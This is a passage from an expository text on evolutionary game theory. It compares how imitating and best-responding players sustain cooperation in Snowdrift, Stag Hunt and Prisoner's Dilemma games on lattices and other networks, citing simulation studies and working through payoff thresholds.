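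Each of these simulations keeps the mutation rate constant, but real populations may experiment more at some times than at others. *Exploring the performance of volatile mutations on evolutionary game dynamics in complex networks* (2023) varies the rate in games including the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. *Stable leaders pave the way for cooperation under time-dependent exploration rates* (2021) suggests that outside shocks can change how much people explore, and studies what happens when exploration goes from strong to weak.

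In the public goods game with punishment, the outcome could depend on a population's earlier mutation rate as well as its current one. At μ = 0.2, the game has two stable states, one cooperative and one defecting. A large population whose mutation rate falls from 0.5 to 0.2 starts near the cooperative state and should stay there. A large population whose rate rises from 0.01 to 0.2 starts with almost universal defection and should remain close to it.

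## Simulations in which players best-respond to their neighbours

On Nowak's lattice with T = 1.5, a cluster of cooperators grows because defectors at its edge copy successful cooperators. If players best-respond instead, even cooperators inside the cluster defect. A cooperator surrounded by eight cooperators earns 8 but would earn 8 × 1.5 = 12 by defecting, so it defects at the next revision, whereas a copier in the same place would keep cooperating because it has no defector to copy.

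Among copiers, cooperation is safest in the middle of a cluster, but best responders gain most from defecting there. They gain 4 points in the middle and 2.5 at a straight border, where a cooperator with five cooperating neighbours earns 5 when S = 0 and could earn 7.5 by defecting. The arrangement of the players doesn't affect the outcome, because defection is the best response to any mix of neighbours. If a tenth of the players revise in each round, fewer than 1 per cent of a fully cooperative population still cooperates after 44 rounds. The only exception is at S = 0 exactly, where a player with eight defecting neighbours earns nothing whether it cooperates or defects, and noise can then sustain some cooperation.

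In Snowdrift and the Stag Hunt, the best reply depends on what the neighbours do, so a network could in principle make a difference.

### Two answers about the Snowdrift game

Most simulations of Snowdrift vary a single number, r, derived from the story of the two drivers. If getting home is worth b and clearing the road takes c in effort, each driver gets b − c/2 when both shovel. Dividing all the payoffs by this amount gives T = 1 + r and S = 1 − r, where r = c/(2b − c). The drivers in the earlier example, with b = 1.5 and c = 1, have r = 0.5. r approaches 1 as c rises towards b, where clearing the road alone is barely worth the effort. In a well-mixed population, the share of cooperators settles at 1 − r.

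In 2004 Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported in *Nature* that a lattice usually lowers this share. Their players used a form of proportional imitation. *Cooperation in structured populations* (Hauert, 2004), an online companion to the paper, uses the result to caution against the belief that spatial structure always favours cooperation. A later review, *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* (Doebeli and Hauert, 2005), specifies that the lattice helped only when r was small. At moderate r there were fewer cooperators than in a well-mixed population, and at high r they died out.

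Doebeli and Hauert explain this by the shape of the clusters. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperators survive in large, compact groups. In Snowdrift, a player does better by doing the opposite of its neighbours, so cooperators form thin, branching threads with defectors on both sides. EvoLudo, Hauert's website of interactive simulations, shows how these threads arise from a broad stripe of cooperators. At first the straight border holds, and cooperators grow branches into the defectors' territory. Once the border is ragged, defectors get in and reduce the stripe to thin threads.

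The extinction at high r also depends on what copiers compare. When r = 0.8, T = 1.8 and S = 0.2. A lone cooperator among eight defectors earns 8 × 0.2 = 1.6, while each of those defectors earns 1.8. The cooperator may therefore copy one of them, but it would then earn 0, because the defectors' 1.8 comes entirely from its cooperation. A best responder compares the 1.6 it earns by cooperating with the 0 it would earn by defecting, so it keeps cooperating.

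In *Spatial snowdrift game with myopic agents*, Sysi-Aho, Saramäki and colleagues (2005) ran the same game with best responders. They used a lattice of 100 × 100 players, who revised one at a time in random order. A player who would have done better with the other strategy switched to it with probability p. Cooperation persisted over the whole range of r. With eight neighbours, the share of cooperators was about 70 per cent at r = 0.2 and about 30 per cent at r = 0.8, compared with 80 and 20 per cent in a well-mixed population. The lattice therefore lowered cooperation at low r and raised it at high r, whereas among copiers it lowered cooperation over most of the range, and did so most at high r.

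The value of p affected only how quickly the population settled, and starting with more cooperators or more defectors made little difference. But if all dissatisfied players switched at the same moment, the population could swing back and forth, as in the best-shot game.

### Why cooperation falls in steps

The share of cooperators in Sysi-Aho and colleagues' simulations doesn't fall smoothly as r rises. It stays level and then drops, and the reason is that neighbours come in whole numbers. Suppose j of a player's n neighbours cooperate. Cooperating earns j + (n − j)(1 − r) and defecting earns j(1 + r), so cooperation is better when

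(n − j)(1 − r) > jr, which simplifies to j/n < 1 − r.

A player therefore cooperates when the cooperating share of neighbours is below 1 − r. With four neighbours, the threshold is 2.8 cooperating neighbours at r = 0.3 and 2.2 at r = 0.45. In both cases the player cooperates when at most two neighbours do, so the population behaves identically. Behaviour changes only when r passes 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. With eight neighbours, it changes at every multiple of 1/8.

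The same rule explains the differences from a well-mixed population, which are easiest to see at the two ends of the range of r. With eight neighbours and r below 1/8, a player defects only if all eight neighbours cooperate. No two defectors can be adjacent, so at most one player in four defects. Every cooperator must have a defector next to it, or it would defect too, so at least one player in nine defects. The share of cooperators is therefore between 75 and 89 per cent, even at r = 0.05, where a well-mixed population would have 95 per cent. When r is above 7/8, a player cooperates only if no neighbour does, and by the same reasoning between 11 and 25 per cent of players cooperate. A well-mixed population would have 5 per cent at r = 0.95.

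Between these extremes, many arrangements satisfy every player at once. Four cooperators can occupy a player's eight neighbouring squares in 70 ways, whereas one cooperator has only eight possible positions. Sysi-Aho and colleagues found the most irregular patterns at r near 0.5, and the final pattern varied from run to run.

### Checkerboards

With four neighbours, Snowdrift has a simple resting state in which cooperators and defectors alternate like the squares of a chessboard. Each cooperator has four defecting neighbours and earns 4S, more than the 0 it would earn by defecting. Each defector has four cooperating neighbours and earns 4T, more than the 4 it would earn by cooperating. No player can gain by switching in any Snowdrift game, however high r is.

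Copiers cannot maintain this pattern. At r = 0.8 the cooperators earn 0.8 and the defectors 7.2, and all of a cooperator's neighbours are defectors. If all players imitate the best at the same time, the whole population defects after one round. Best responders maintain the pattern, despite its very unequal payoffs, because they ignore how much more their neighbours earn.

The checkerboard can also give the population a higher total payoff than universal cooperation. Two neighbours on it earn T + S between them, which is 2.3 when T = 1.8 and S = 0.5, while two cooperators earn 2. For the payoffs that Hauert, Doebeli and Sysi-Aho's group studied, T + S is always 2, so the totals are equal. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Neighborhood size effects on the evolution of cooperation under myopic dynamics*, find that the ordered pattern appears only above a threshold value of the temptation T.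 Below the threshold, cooperators are equally common on both sets of squares.

A random start may produce several checkerboard areas with opposite colourings instead of one perfect board. Where two of these areas meet along a straight line, each player has one neighbour across the line who uses the same strategy. A cooperator there has one cooperating neighbour and a defector has three. Both strategies are still best replies if r is between 1/4 and 3/4, so the boundary stays in place when players best-respond exactly. With eight neighbours, a perfect checkerboard is impossible because some of a player's neighbours are also neighbours of each other. Alternating rows of cooperators and defectors can take its place for the same range of r, with each cooperator having two cooperating neighbours and each defector six.

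### When the network hardly matters

In *Promotion of cooperation on networks?*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) reproduced the conflicting results of the two Snowdrift studies on the same lattice. They concluded that comparing the two studies was basically meaningless, since they used different update rules and covered only one line through the space of possible games. Averaged over all Snowdrift games with T up to 2 and S up to 1, best responders cooperated as much on the lattice as in a well-mixed population. The gains that Sysi-Aho and colleagues had found at high r and the losses at low r cancelled out.

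Roca and colleagues then extended the comparison to other networks and games. They varied S from −1 to 1 and T from 0 to 2, and in each round a player who was not playing a best response switched to one with probability 0.1. The networks were:

- lattices with four, six or eight neighbours;
- random networks in which everyone has the same number of neighbours;
- random networks in which the number varies moderately;
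- small-world networks, which are mostly local but have a few long-distance links;
- two kinds of scale-free network, in which a few players have very many links;
- a complete network, in which everyone is linked to everyone else, as the well-mixed reference.

When half the players cooperated at the start, average cooperation in each of the four games and the way cooperation varied with S and T were practically the same on every network. The only visible difference was a slight shift in the steps in Snowdrift. The results did not change when the simulations ran up to ten times longer, when the revision probability was 0.01, or when players revised one at a time. In contrast, the choice of network had strongly affected copiers in the same researchers' earlier work.

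The results for Harmony and the Prisoner's Dilemma are unsurprising, because in each game one strategy is the best reply whatever the neighbours do. But in the Stag Hunt, a player cooperates if the share of neighbours who cooperate exceeds S/(S + T − 1). This threshold is below one half when S is greater than T − 1, which is also the condition for cooperation to be risk-dominant. When half the population cooperates at the start, a typical player on any network sees about half of the neighbours cooperating, so most players cooperate if the threshold is below one half and defect if it is above. The first revisions then push the population further in the same direction.

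### Flat borders and kinks

The network mattered in the Stag Hunt when only a third of the players cooperated at first. In a well-mixed population, cooperation then wins only if the share of cooperators it needs is below one third. On lattices with four or six neighbours, it won in all the games where it would have won from an even split, and these games cover about twice as much of the Stag Hunt region. Starting with two thirds cooperating had the mirror-image effect, with defection taking over on the lattice in games where a well-mixed population would have kept cooperating.

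The lattice with eight neighbours gave mixed outcomes in part of this region, and Roca and colleagues examined one such game, with T = 0.2 and S = −0.6. In this game a player cooperates if at least 43 per cent of neighbours do, which means at least four of the eight. If a third of a well-mixed population cooperated at first, everyone would end up defecting. On a lattice with the same initial share of cooperators, about 26 per cent of players have at least four cooperating neighbours by chance. Isolated cooperators soon switch to defection, but the densest groups survive, and in the run that Roca and colleagues illustrate, these groups grew until everyone cooperated.

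Whether a group grows depends on the shape of its border. At a flat border, a defector touches three cooperators and five defectors. It would earn 3 + 5S by cooperating and 3T by defecting, so it switches if S is above 3(T − 1)/5. A cooperator at the border touches five cooperators and three defectors, and switches if S is below 5(T − 1)/3. Between these two values, no player at the border switches.

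A kink is a place where a flat border steps forward by one square. The defector in the corner of the step touches one more cooperator than the other defectors, and the cooperator at the tip touches one fewer than the other cooperators, so each has four cooperating and four defecting neighbours.

| Player | Cooperating neighbours | Switches if | Condition at T = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defector at a flat border | 3 of 8 | S > 3(T − 1)/5 | S > −0.48 |
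| Cooperator at a flat border | 5 of 8 | S < 5(T − 1)/3 | S < −1.33 |
| Defector at a kink | 4 of 8 | S > T − 1 | S > −0.8 |
| Cooperator at a kink | 4 of 8 | S < T − 1 | S < −0.8 |

At S = −0.6, flat borders do not move, but the defector at a kink switches to cooperation. This moves the kink one square along the border, where the next defector touches four cooperators and switches too, so one kink can add a whole row to the cluster. When the kink reaches the end of the row, that side is flat again and stops moving unless another advancing cluster runs into it. A kink stands still only if S is exactly T − 1, so in this range the accidental shapes of the first clusters determine whether cooperation spreads everywhere or gets stuck.

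Diagonal borders are as stable as flat ones when players have eight neighbours, but less stable when players have four, because each defector along a diagonal then touches two cooperators, the same number as at a kink. Clusters from a random start have many diagonal stretches, which helps explain why Roca and colleagues never found a stuck mixture on the four-neighbour lattice. On the eight-neighbour lattice, stuck mixtures became rarer as the population grew and were negligible in the largest populations. A bigger lattice is more likely to contain at least one cluster with the right shape, and one can be enough to prevent a stuck mixture. Roca and colleagues note that real groups are finite, so lasting mixtures could still occur in them.

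These simulations had no mutation. A mutant cooperator beside a flat border would create the missing kink and let a stuck cluster grow again, just as a mutant restarts the growth of a block of hare hunters on a square grid.

On random and scale-free networks, simulations that started with one third of players cooperating also produced somewhat more cooperation than in a well-mixed population, though less than on lattices. Clusters on these networks have no regular borders to analyse, and Roca and colleagues tentatively attribute the extra cooperation to weak correlations that develop between distant players.

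### Claims that structure promotes cooperation

Sysi-Aho and colleagues warned in 2005 that nobody can draw general conclusions about the effect of space in Snowdrift without considering the update rule. The same year, Doebeli and Hauert called their own result robust against changes in neighbourhood size and update rules. The two statements are easier to reconcile if "update rules" means variants of copying by payoff differences. The changes EvoLudo lists as leaving the result intact are simultaneous or one-at-a-time revision and different lattice shapes, none of which lets players switch to a strategy that no neighbour is using.

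The result does not hold even for all copying rules. In their review of evolutionary games, Roca and colleagues found that in these Snowdrift games, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the lattice helped cooperators up to a much higher T under "imitate the best" than under proportional imitation. Above those values of T, the lattice lowered cooperation in Snowdrift. Roca and colleagues point out that the two games meet at S = 0, where defection is the only stable outcome for both in a well-mixed population. A sudden reversal in the effect of space at that boundary would be odd, and none occurs when both games use the same rule. The apparent contrast arose because Nowak and May's Prisoner's Dilemma used "imitate the best" and Hauert and Doebeli's Snowdrift did not.

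The choice of games matters as much as the choice of rule. On the eight-neighbour lattice, proportional imitation reduces cooperation in Snowdrift but greatly increases it in the Stag Hunt. Researchers who each studied only one of these games would therefore reach opposite conclusions about the effect of structure. Roca and colleagues ask whether "promotion of cooperation" refers to one line of payoffs, the average over one type of game, or all the games together. They want such claims to name the game, the network and the rule, and to imply nothing broader that hasn't been checked. *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (2008), an earlier study by the same three researchers, also disputes the claim that space robustly benefits cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

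They also argue, more speculatively, that if a rule that demands more intelligence makes the network almost irrelevant, networks may matter less to real economic behaviour than studies of copying suggest. This would follow if people in economic settings behave more like best responders than copiers, which simulations can't establish.

### A partial cooperator

Best response can still reverse the effect of a lattice in games with a third strategy. Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2023), in *Restoring spatial cooperation with myopic agents in a three-strategy social dilemma*, add a "quasi-cooperator", who contributes less than a full cooperator but loses less to defectors. One set of payoffs from their model follows.

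| | The other cooperates | The other quasi-cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| **Quasi-cooperate** | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| **Defect** | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 |

In this model, cooperators and defectors play a Prisoner's Dilemma, while quasi-cooperators and defectors play Snowdrift. Quasi-cooperators can survive alongside defectors in a well-mixed population of copiers, but on a lattice, copying eliminated both kinds of cooperator at payoffs like these. A lone quasi-cooperator among four defectors earns 0.4 and sees its neighbours earning 0.8, so it tends to copy them, as the lone shoveller does. When Lee and colleagues replaced copying with the logit rule, both kinds of cooperator survived at every level of temptation they tried.

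Lee and colleagues also compared well-mixed and lattice populations of copiers at 14,641 combinations of payoffs. Defectors took over completely at many more of these combinations on the lattice, especially where quasi-cooperators and defectors played Snowdrift. The lattice helped only when quasi-cooperators were particularly well protected against defectors.

Noise may explain some of the survival under the logit rule. Lee and colleagues set k = 0.5, at which a defector with four defecting neighbours who considers full cooperation adopts it 31 per cent of the time, even though switching lowers its payoff by 0.4. All three strategies were present throughout the range under this rule, and so much noise would tend to produce that result. Runs with less noise would show how much of the cooperation consists of best replies.

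### Solving the problem alone

A different third strategy causes more trouble for best responders than for copiers. Takesue (2026), in *Myopic Best Response as a Double-Edged Mechanism in Networked Social Dilemmas*, studies Snowdrift with an "individual solution". Each driver could also hire a tow truck that rescues only their own car. Getting home is worth b, and clearing the road takes 2 units of effort, or 1 each if both shovel. The tow truck costs h, between 1 and 2, so hiring it is worse than sharing the work but better than doing all of it.

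| | The other cooperates | The other defects | The other uses the individual solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | b − 1 | b − 2 | b − 2 |
| **Defect** | b | 0 | 0 |
| **Individual solution** | b − h | b − h | b − h |

Takesue places the players on a lattice with four neighbours each. They follow the logit rule with little noise and mutate about once in a million revisions. Only the number of cooperating neighbours affects a player's choice, because defectors and users of the individual solution contribute equally little to others. With b = 2.6 and h = 1.8, the totals from four games are:

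| Cooperating neighbours | Cooperate | Defect | Individual solution | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 0 | 3.2 | Individual solution |
| 1 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 3.2 | Cooperate |
| 2 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 3.2 | Defect |
| 3 | 5.4 | 7.8 | 3.2 | Defect |
| 4 | 6.4 | 10.4 | 3.2 | Defect |

All three strategies coexist in this case. When everyone cooperates at first, players begin to defect because they have four cooperating neighbours. Some players then have only defecting neighbours and switch to the individual solution, while those with a single cooperating neighbour cooperate.

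The row with one cooperating neighbour determines whether cooperation can last. Cooperating there earns (b − 1) + 3(b − 2) = 4b − 7. This is more than the b from defecting if b is above 7/3, and more than the 4(b − h) from the individual solution if h is above 7/4. If either condition fails, a cooperator's neighbours have a better option than cooperating. In the simulations, these two thresholds quite accurately separated the cases where everyone used the individual solution from those where all three strategies coexisted. When b was below 7/3, cooperation appeared only when h was close to 2.

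The thresholds no longer apply when b is above 3. Cooperation is then the best alternative to defection even with two cooperating neighbours, so cooperators can support one another in larger groups and may survive at values of h below 7/4. When b is above 5, the individual solution nearly disappears. It survives only where four defectors surround its user, and each of those defectors typically has three cooperating neighbours. Such a defector earns 3b by defecting and would earn 4b − 5 by cooperating, so it switches to cooperation when b exceeds 5, and the user in the middle then switches too.

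In Takesue's earlier simulations of the same game with copiers, a network widened the range of payoffs at which cooperators survived. The three strategies replaced one another in a cycle, in which defectors exploited cooperators, the individual solution replaced defection, and cooperators replaced the individual solution. The last step is easier for copiers than for best responders. At a flat border between cooperators and users of the individual solution, a cooperator has three cooperating neighbours and earns 4b − 5, which is more than the individual solution's 4(b − h) if h is above 5/4. A copier across the border may therefore switch to cooperation once h passes 5/4. A best responder in the same place would have only one cooperating neighbour, so it doesn't switch until h is above 7/4.

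### Fewer neighbours

As the neighbourhood grows, Takesue's threshold for b falls and the threshold for h rises. A player with n neighbours, one of whom cooperates, earns nb − (2n − 1) by cooperating. Cooperating is the best reply if b is above (2n − 1)/(n − 1) and h is above (2n − 1)/n.

| Neighbours | b must exceed | h must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.33 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 2.14 | 1.875 |

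With fewer neighbours, cooperation can compete with an individual solution that takes less from a player's payoff, because each cooperating neighbour contributes a larger share of that payoff. But cooperation also needs a larger benefit, because defecting against that neighbour is more tempting. Simulations with exact best response matched the calculated thresholds for two, four and eight neighbours, and replacing up to 15 per cent of the links with random ones did not change them. With more noise and only two neighbours, cooperation emerged more gradually than expected from the calculation.

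Cooperation is possible in Takesue's simulations of a well-mixed population, although extending the formulas to very large n would suggest otherwise, since h would have to exceed 2. A player there responds to the overall share of cooperators, which can be well above one in n. A mixture of cooperators and defectors can resist the individual solution if h is above b/(b − 1), or 1.67 when b = 2.5. The four-neighbour lattice requires 1.75 at the same b, so local interaction makes cooperation slightly harder in this case.

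### Where the first cooperator comes from

If everyone uses the individual solution, a lone cooperator would earn 4b − 8 instead of 4(b − h). With b = 2.6 and h = 1.8, this is 2.4 instead of 3.2. Everyone would earn more if all of them cooperated, but exact best response will never introduce a cooperator into this population, so the first one has to come from mutation.

Under the logit rule, errors can also introduce cooperators if there is enough noise. At k = 0.1, a player in this population cooperates by mistake about three times in 10,000 revisions, a thousand times as often as mutation produces a cooperator at Takesue's rate. At k = 0.05, such mistakes happen about once in nine million revisions, and mutation produces cooperators three times as often. In a typical run of 10,000 players over 20,000 rounds, mutation produces about 67 cooperators before Takesue begins to measure the outcome.

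What happens to such a mutant depends on its neighbours' best reply. Like a lone hare hunter on the ring, the mutant does best by switching back, but each of its four neighbours now does best by joining it. In four cases out of five, one of them revises before the mutant does, and the two adjacent cooperators then have a reason to continue cooperating. If h were 1.7, the neighbours would keep the individual solution, and the mutant would abandon cooperation at its next revision.

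## Simulations in which copiers and best responders share a population

In the simulations so far, all players have used the same update rule. But in experiments, often some people copy and others best-respond, and a mixed population does not necessarily behave like an average of a population of only copiers and one of only best responders. Best responders can introduce strategies that copiers then spread, but they can also break up the clusters that cooperating copiers need to survive.

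### A fixed share of logit players

Amaral and Javarone assigned each player one update rule for the whole simulation. A fraction α of the players used the logit rule, and the rest copied neighbours by the Fermi rule. Both rules used k = 0.1. In the main simulations, 10,000 players occupied a lattice with four neighbours each, and half of them cooperated at the start. S was set to 0, which makes the game a weak Prisoner's Dilemma when T is above 1.

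Amaral and Javarone also derive an equation for a well-mixed population. Let x be the share of cooperators, and let A = x(1 − T) + (1 − x)S be the average payoff advantage of cooperating over defecting. If p = 1/(1 + exp(−A/k)), their equation simplifies to

dx/dt = (1 − α) x(1 − x)(2p − 1) + α(p − x).

The first term comes from copying and is zero whenever everyone uses the same strategy. The second comes from the logit players, who pull the share of cooperators towards p. Like mutation, even a few logit players prevent the population from resting at universal cooperation or universal defection.

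With S = 0 and T = 1.5, the share of cooperators settles at 0 if everyone copies, at 24 per cent if everyone uses the logit rule and at 20 per cent in an even mix. The result for the even mix is closer to that of the logit population than to the average of the two, which is 12 per cent. In the well-mixed equation, raising the share of logit players, α, always increases cooperation when T is above 1 and reduces it when T is below 1. At T = 1, the share of cooperators settles at one half for any α above 0.

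The equation treats every player as if they used the average of the two rules. Calculating the two groups separately for T = 1.5 gives 29 per cent cooperators among the logit players and 8 per cent among the copiers, or 18 per cent overall. Copiers cooperate only because the logit players keep reintroducing cooperation.

### Why a mixture can cooperate less than either group alone

On the lattice, adding logit players has a less regular effect. For T between about 0.8 and 1.03, an even mix of copiers and logit players cooperated less than a population made up entirely of either type. A small minority of logit players could cause much of this loss of cooperation. At T = 1, defecting copiers were most numerous when only 20 per cent of players used the logit rule.

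Near T = 1, cooperating copiers survive by forming compact clusters, and Amaral and Javarone's snapshots of the lattice show these clusters dissolving as logit players become more common. A logit player with four cooperating neighbours earns 4 by cooperating and 4T by defecting. If it defects, each of those neighbours has at most three cooperating neighbours of its own and earns at most 3. Defecting lowers the logit player's own payoff when T is below 1, but the player still earns more than these neighbours if T is above 0.75, which explains why the clusters dissolve.

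| T | Chance that a logit player with four cooperating neighbours defects | Chance that a cooperator earning 3 copies this defector after looking at it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.03% | 88% |
| 0.9 | 1.8% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 50% | nearly 100% |
| 1.03 | 77% | nearly 100% |

A lone cooperator among four defectors, however, earns 0 while each defector earns T, so copiers hardly ever adopt its strategy. At T = 1 and S = 0, both strategies always earn the same, so logit players choose between them at random. In effect, they mutate at every revision, and the copiers around them pass on defection much more readily than cooperation.

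Copiers also weaken cooperation among the logit players. When T is below 1, a logit player earns 1 − T more by cooperating than by defecting for each cooperating neighbour. At T = 0.9, it cooperates 98 per cent of the time with four cooperating neighbours, 73 per cent with one and 50 per cent with none. Once nearby copiers have switched to defection, logit players defect more often, which gives the copiers more defectors to copy.

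Above T = 1.04, cooperation nearly disappears in a population of copiers, so there are no clusters of cooperators left to break up. In this range, a population of only logit players cooperates more than any mixture.

Amaral and Javarone found similar dips on a triangular lattice, for T between 0.95 and 1.25, and near T = 1 on random and scale-free networks. They also varied S and compared mixtures containing 20 per cent logit players with the weighted average of the two pure populations. The largest differences were in Stag Hunts close to the line S = T − 1, where neither strategy is risk-dominant. Mixing lowered the share of cooperators by as much as 0.8 in some of these games and raised it by up to 0.2 in others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mixing changed almost nothing except near S = 0.

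### Do innovative rules sustain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma?

Amaral and Javarone cite earlier studies as evidence that a population using only innovative rules can sustain cooperation over a wide range of payoffs. Roca and colleagues found that exact best responders all defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The two findings are compatible for the logit rule, because cooperation under that rule depends on noise and on S being close to 0.

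In a well-mixed population of logit players, the share of cooperators settles where x = p. With S = 0, T = 1.5 and k = 0.1, this means

x = 1/(1 + exp(5x)),

which gives about 0.24. When nearly everyone defects, a cooperator loses almost nothing, so players choose cooperation almost half the time. As cooperators become more common, defecting against them becomes more profitable, and this limits their share. If S is −0.5 instead, a cooperator loses 0.5 on average whatever the others do. The share falls to 1/(1 + exp(5)), or about 0.007.

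| S, with T = 1.5 | Cooperators at k = 0.1 | Cooperators at k = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 5.6% |
| −0.05 | 20% | 0.5% |
| −0.1 | 16% | 0.005% |
| −0.5 | 0.7% | practically none |

Players in this population cooperate only by mistake, so cooperation disappears in every row as the noise goes to zero. This agrees with the result for exact best response.

*Ordering in spatial evolutionary games for pairwise collective strategy updates* (Szabó, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2010) reports the same effect on a lattice with four neighbours, S = 0 and k = 0.25. At high T, about 23 per cent of logit players cooperated, whereas cooperation among copiers died out at T = 1.07. When T is very high, a logit player with at least one cooperating neighbour almost always defects, while a player with none chooses at random, so the cooperators are mostly isolated and don't support one another. Szabó and colleagues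 note that lone cooperators become less likely when S is negative. At S = −0.5, a player among four defectors would cooperate in only 0.03 per cent of revisions.

*Stochastic win-stay-lose-shift strategy with dynamic aspirations in evolutionary social dilemmas* (Amaral, Wardil and colleagues, 2016), another of the studies behind the claim, uses a different innovative rule, in which players tend to switch when they earn less than their neighbours' average. Cooperators survived in all the games studied, including Prisoner's Dilemmas with a negative S. For S = 0, a very high T and no noise, an approximate equation gives about 21 per cent cooperators. A defector with no cooperating neighbours earns nothing, which is less than its neighbours' average, so it tends to switch to cooperating.

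This cooperation arises because players are dissatisfied, and it doesn't require them to be nearly indifferent between strategies. Innovative rules can therefore sustain cooperation in a strict Prisoner's Dilemma if they make players abandon disappointing strategies, but under best response, cooperation persists only through errors.

### Adding aspirations and mutation to copying

Takesue mixed copiers with win-stay-lose-shift players in the weak Prisoner's Dilemma and let all players mutate. Each player had eight neighbours and kept the same update rule throughout. The win-stay-lose-shift players aspired to a fixed payoff of A per neighbour.

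With A = 0.5, adding some win-stay-lose-shift players to a population of copiers usually reduced cooperation, and mutation reduced it further. Both put defectors inside clusters of cooperators, so when mutation was more frequent, it took fewer win-stay-lose-shift players to make cooperation collapse. Populations of mostly win-stay-lose-shift players withstood mutation better. As defectors spread, more of these players became dissatisfied with their low payoffs and switched to cooperation, whereas copiers could not rebuild their clusters.

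When aspirations were low and mutation was frequent (A = 0.1 and μ = 0.1), however, a mixture could cooperate more than the weighted average of the two pure populations, often by more than 10 percentage points. At A = 0.1, a player is satisfied with a total payoff of 0.8, so a cooperator who earns 2 from two cooperating neighbours almost never switches. At A = 0.5, the player needs 4, and the same cooperator switches almost every time. Players with low aspirations therefore kept cooperating while mutation broke up the copiers' clusters, and cooperation also rose among neighbouring copiers.

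A negative S would make cooperators less satisfied, so the low-aspiration players would probably be less steady in a strict Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Mixing rules by player or by occasion

In these models each player always uses the same rule, but a person might copy on one occasion and do something else on the next. Szolnoki and Danku (2018), in *Dynamic-sensitive cooperation in the presence of multiple strategy updating rules*, compared players who keep one rule with players who switch between rules, using two copying rules, Fermi and death-birth. Under death-birth, a player replaces its strategy with a neighbour's, regardless of its own payoff, and is more likely to copy neighbours with higher payoffs.

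In these simulations, the death-birth rule favours cooperators more than the Fermi rule does. When every player used death-birth on a random share q of occasions, even a small q could sustain cooperation if Fermi copying was slow. At T = 1.3 and q = 0.2, cooperators survived when Fermi copying happened at a tenth of the normal rate but died out at the full rate. Much of this effect probably arises because slowing Fermi copying makes death-birth updates relatively more frequent.

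When a fixed share q of the players always used death-birth updating, it helped cooperation only if q was high enough for these players to form a connected network across the lattice. At lower values, they were surrounded by Fermi copiers who all defected, so they had no cooperators to copy, and slowing the Fermi rule made no difference. The same overall proportion of two rules can therefore lead to different levels of cooperation, depending on whether each player uses one rule or both.

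### Whether a mixed population settles down

Hasheminejad and Ramazi (2023), in *Equilibration of Coordinating Imitation and Best-Response Dynamics*, prove that a mixture of copiers and best responders eventually stops changing in a class of coordination games if nobody makes errors, the players form a line or a ring, and they revise one at a time. A player whose neighbours all use its own strategy never switches under either rule. No new group can therefore form inside a group of neighbours who share a strategy, so the number of groups never rises. The proof also covers some tree-shaped networks, but the question remains open for networks in general.

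Well-mixed populations can fluctuate forever if they also contain players who prefer the less common strategy. In *From Discrete to Continuous Mixed Populations of Conformists, Nonconformists, and Imitators*, Aghaeeyan and Ramazi (2026) prove that these swings in each strategy's share shrink to zero as the population grows. Their copiers take the strategy of the highest earner in the whole population, and the other players are exact best responders with different payoffs. Lasting large swings in a big population would therefore have to come from something else, such as network structure or a different copying rule.

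### When the update rule itself spreads

Danku, Wang and Szolnoki (2018), in *Imitate or innovate*, let players change their update rules as well as their strategies. Players sit on a lattice, each with four neighbours, and either copy by the Fermi rule or use the logit rule, which the paper calls best response. In a separate step, players compare payoffs with a neighbour and may adopt the neighbour's update rule while keeping their own strategy. Danku and colleagues could also reduce the payoff of everyone who used a particular rule, to represent the effort of working out a response or of watching others.

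The simulations do not include the Prisoner's Dilemma because almost everyone ends up defecting in it. Copying and best response then produce the same behaviour, so only their costs or chance can determine which rule spreads.

In Snowdrift games without costs, imitation took over when T was close to 1, and best response took over in most other cases. Best responders, unlike copiers, can maintain a checkerboard of cooperators and defectors. The winning rule was usually the one that gave a higher average payoff when everyone used it. More noise reduced the range in which imitation won, because copying errors damage groups of cooperators, while errors do little harm to the checkerboard.

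With a payoff penalty of 0.1 on best response and S = 0.8, the winner switched between imitation and best response three times as T increased. The penalty therefore did not simply widen the range where imitation wins.

| T | Rule that takes over | Most important conversions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | Imitation | Cooperating copiers convert cooperating best responders |
| 1.45 | Best response | Defecting best responders convert copiers of both kinds |
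| 1.7 | Imitation | Defecting copiers convert cooperating best responders |
| 1.9 | Best response | Defecting best responders convert defecting copiers |

The last reversal depends on how many copiers cooperate, and many still do at T = 1.7. Suppose a defecting copier at the border has two cooperating copiers beside it and a cooperating best responder across the border. The copier earns 3 × 1.7 = 5.1. The best responder has four defecting neighbours and earns 4 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 3.1, so the best responder is likely to adopt the copying rule.

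At T = 1.9, defection earns so much among the copiers that few of them still cooperate. A defecting copier at the border may then have no cooperating neighbours and earn nothing. A defecting best responder across the border still has three cooperating neighbours on the checkerboard and earns 3 × 1.9 − 0.1 = 5.6. The copier now adopts the best responder's rule, although both defect and only the best responder has the extra 0.1 deducted from its payoff.

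In the Stag Hunt, imitation did better. At T = 0.35 and S = −0.7, for example, best responders settle on defection and copiers on cooperation. At a straight border, a cooperating copier has three cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour, and earns 3 − 0.7 = 2.3. The best responder across from it defects and earns 0.35. Under its own rule it would keep defecting, because cooperating would earn 1 − 2.1 = −1.1. But the copier earns more, so the best responder is likely to become a copier, and may then copy cooperation too.

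Before the player starts to cooperate, it is a defecting copier, a combination that neither side contained at the start. The defectors behind it have no cooperating neighbours and earn 0. It earns more than they do, so it can pass the copying rule further into their territory. A thin layer of defecting copiers moves ahead of the cooperators and disappears once cooperation has spread everywhere.

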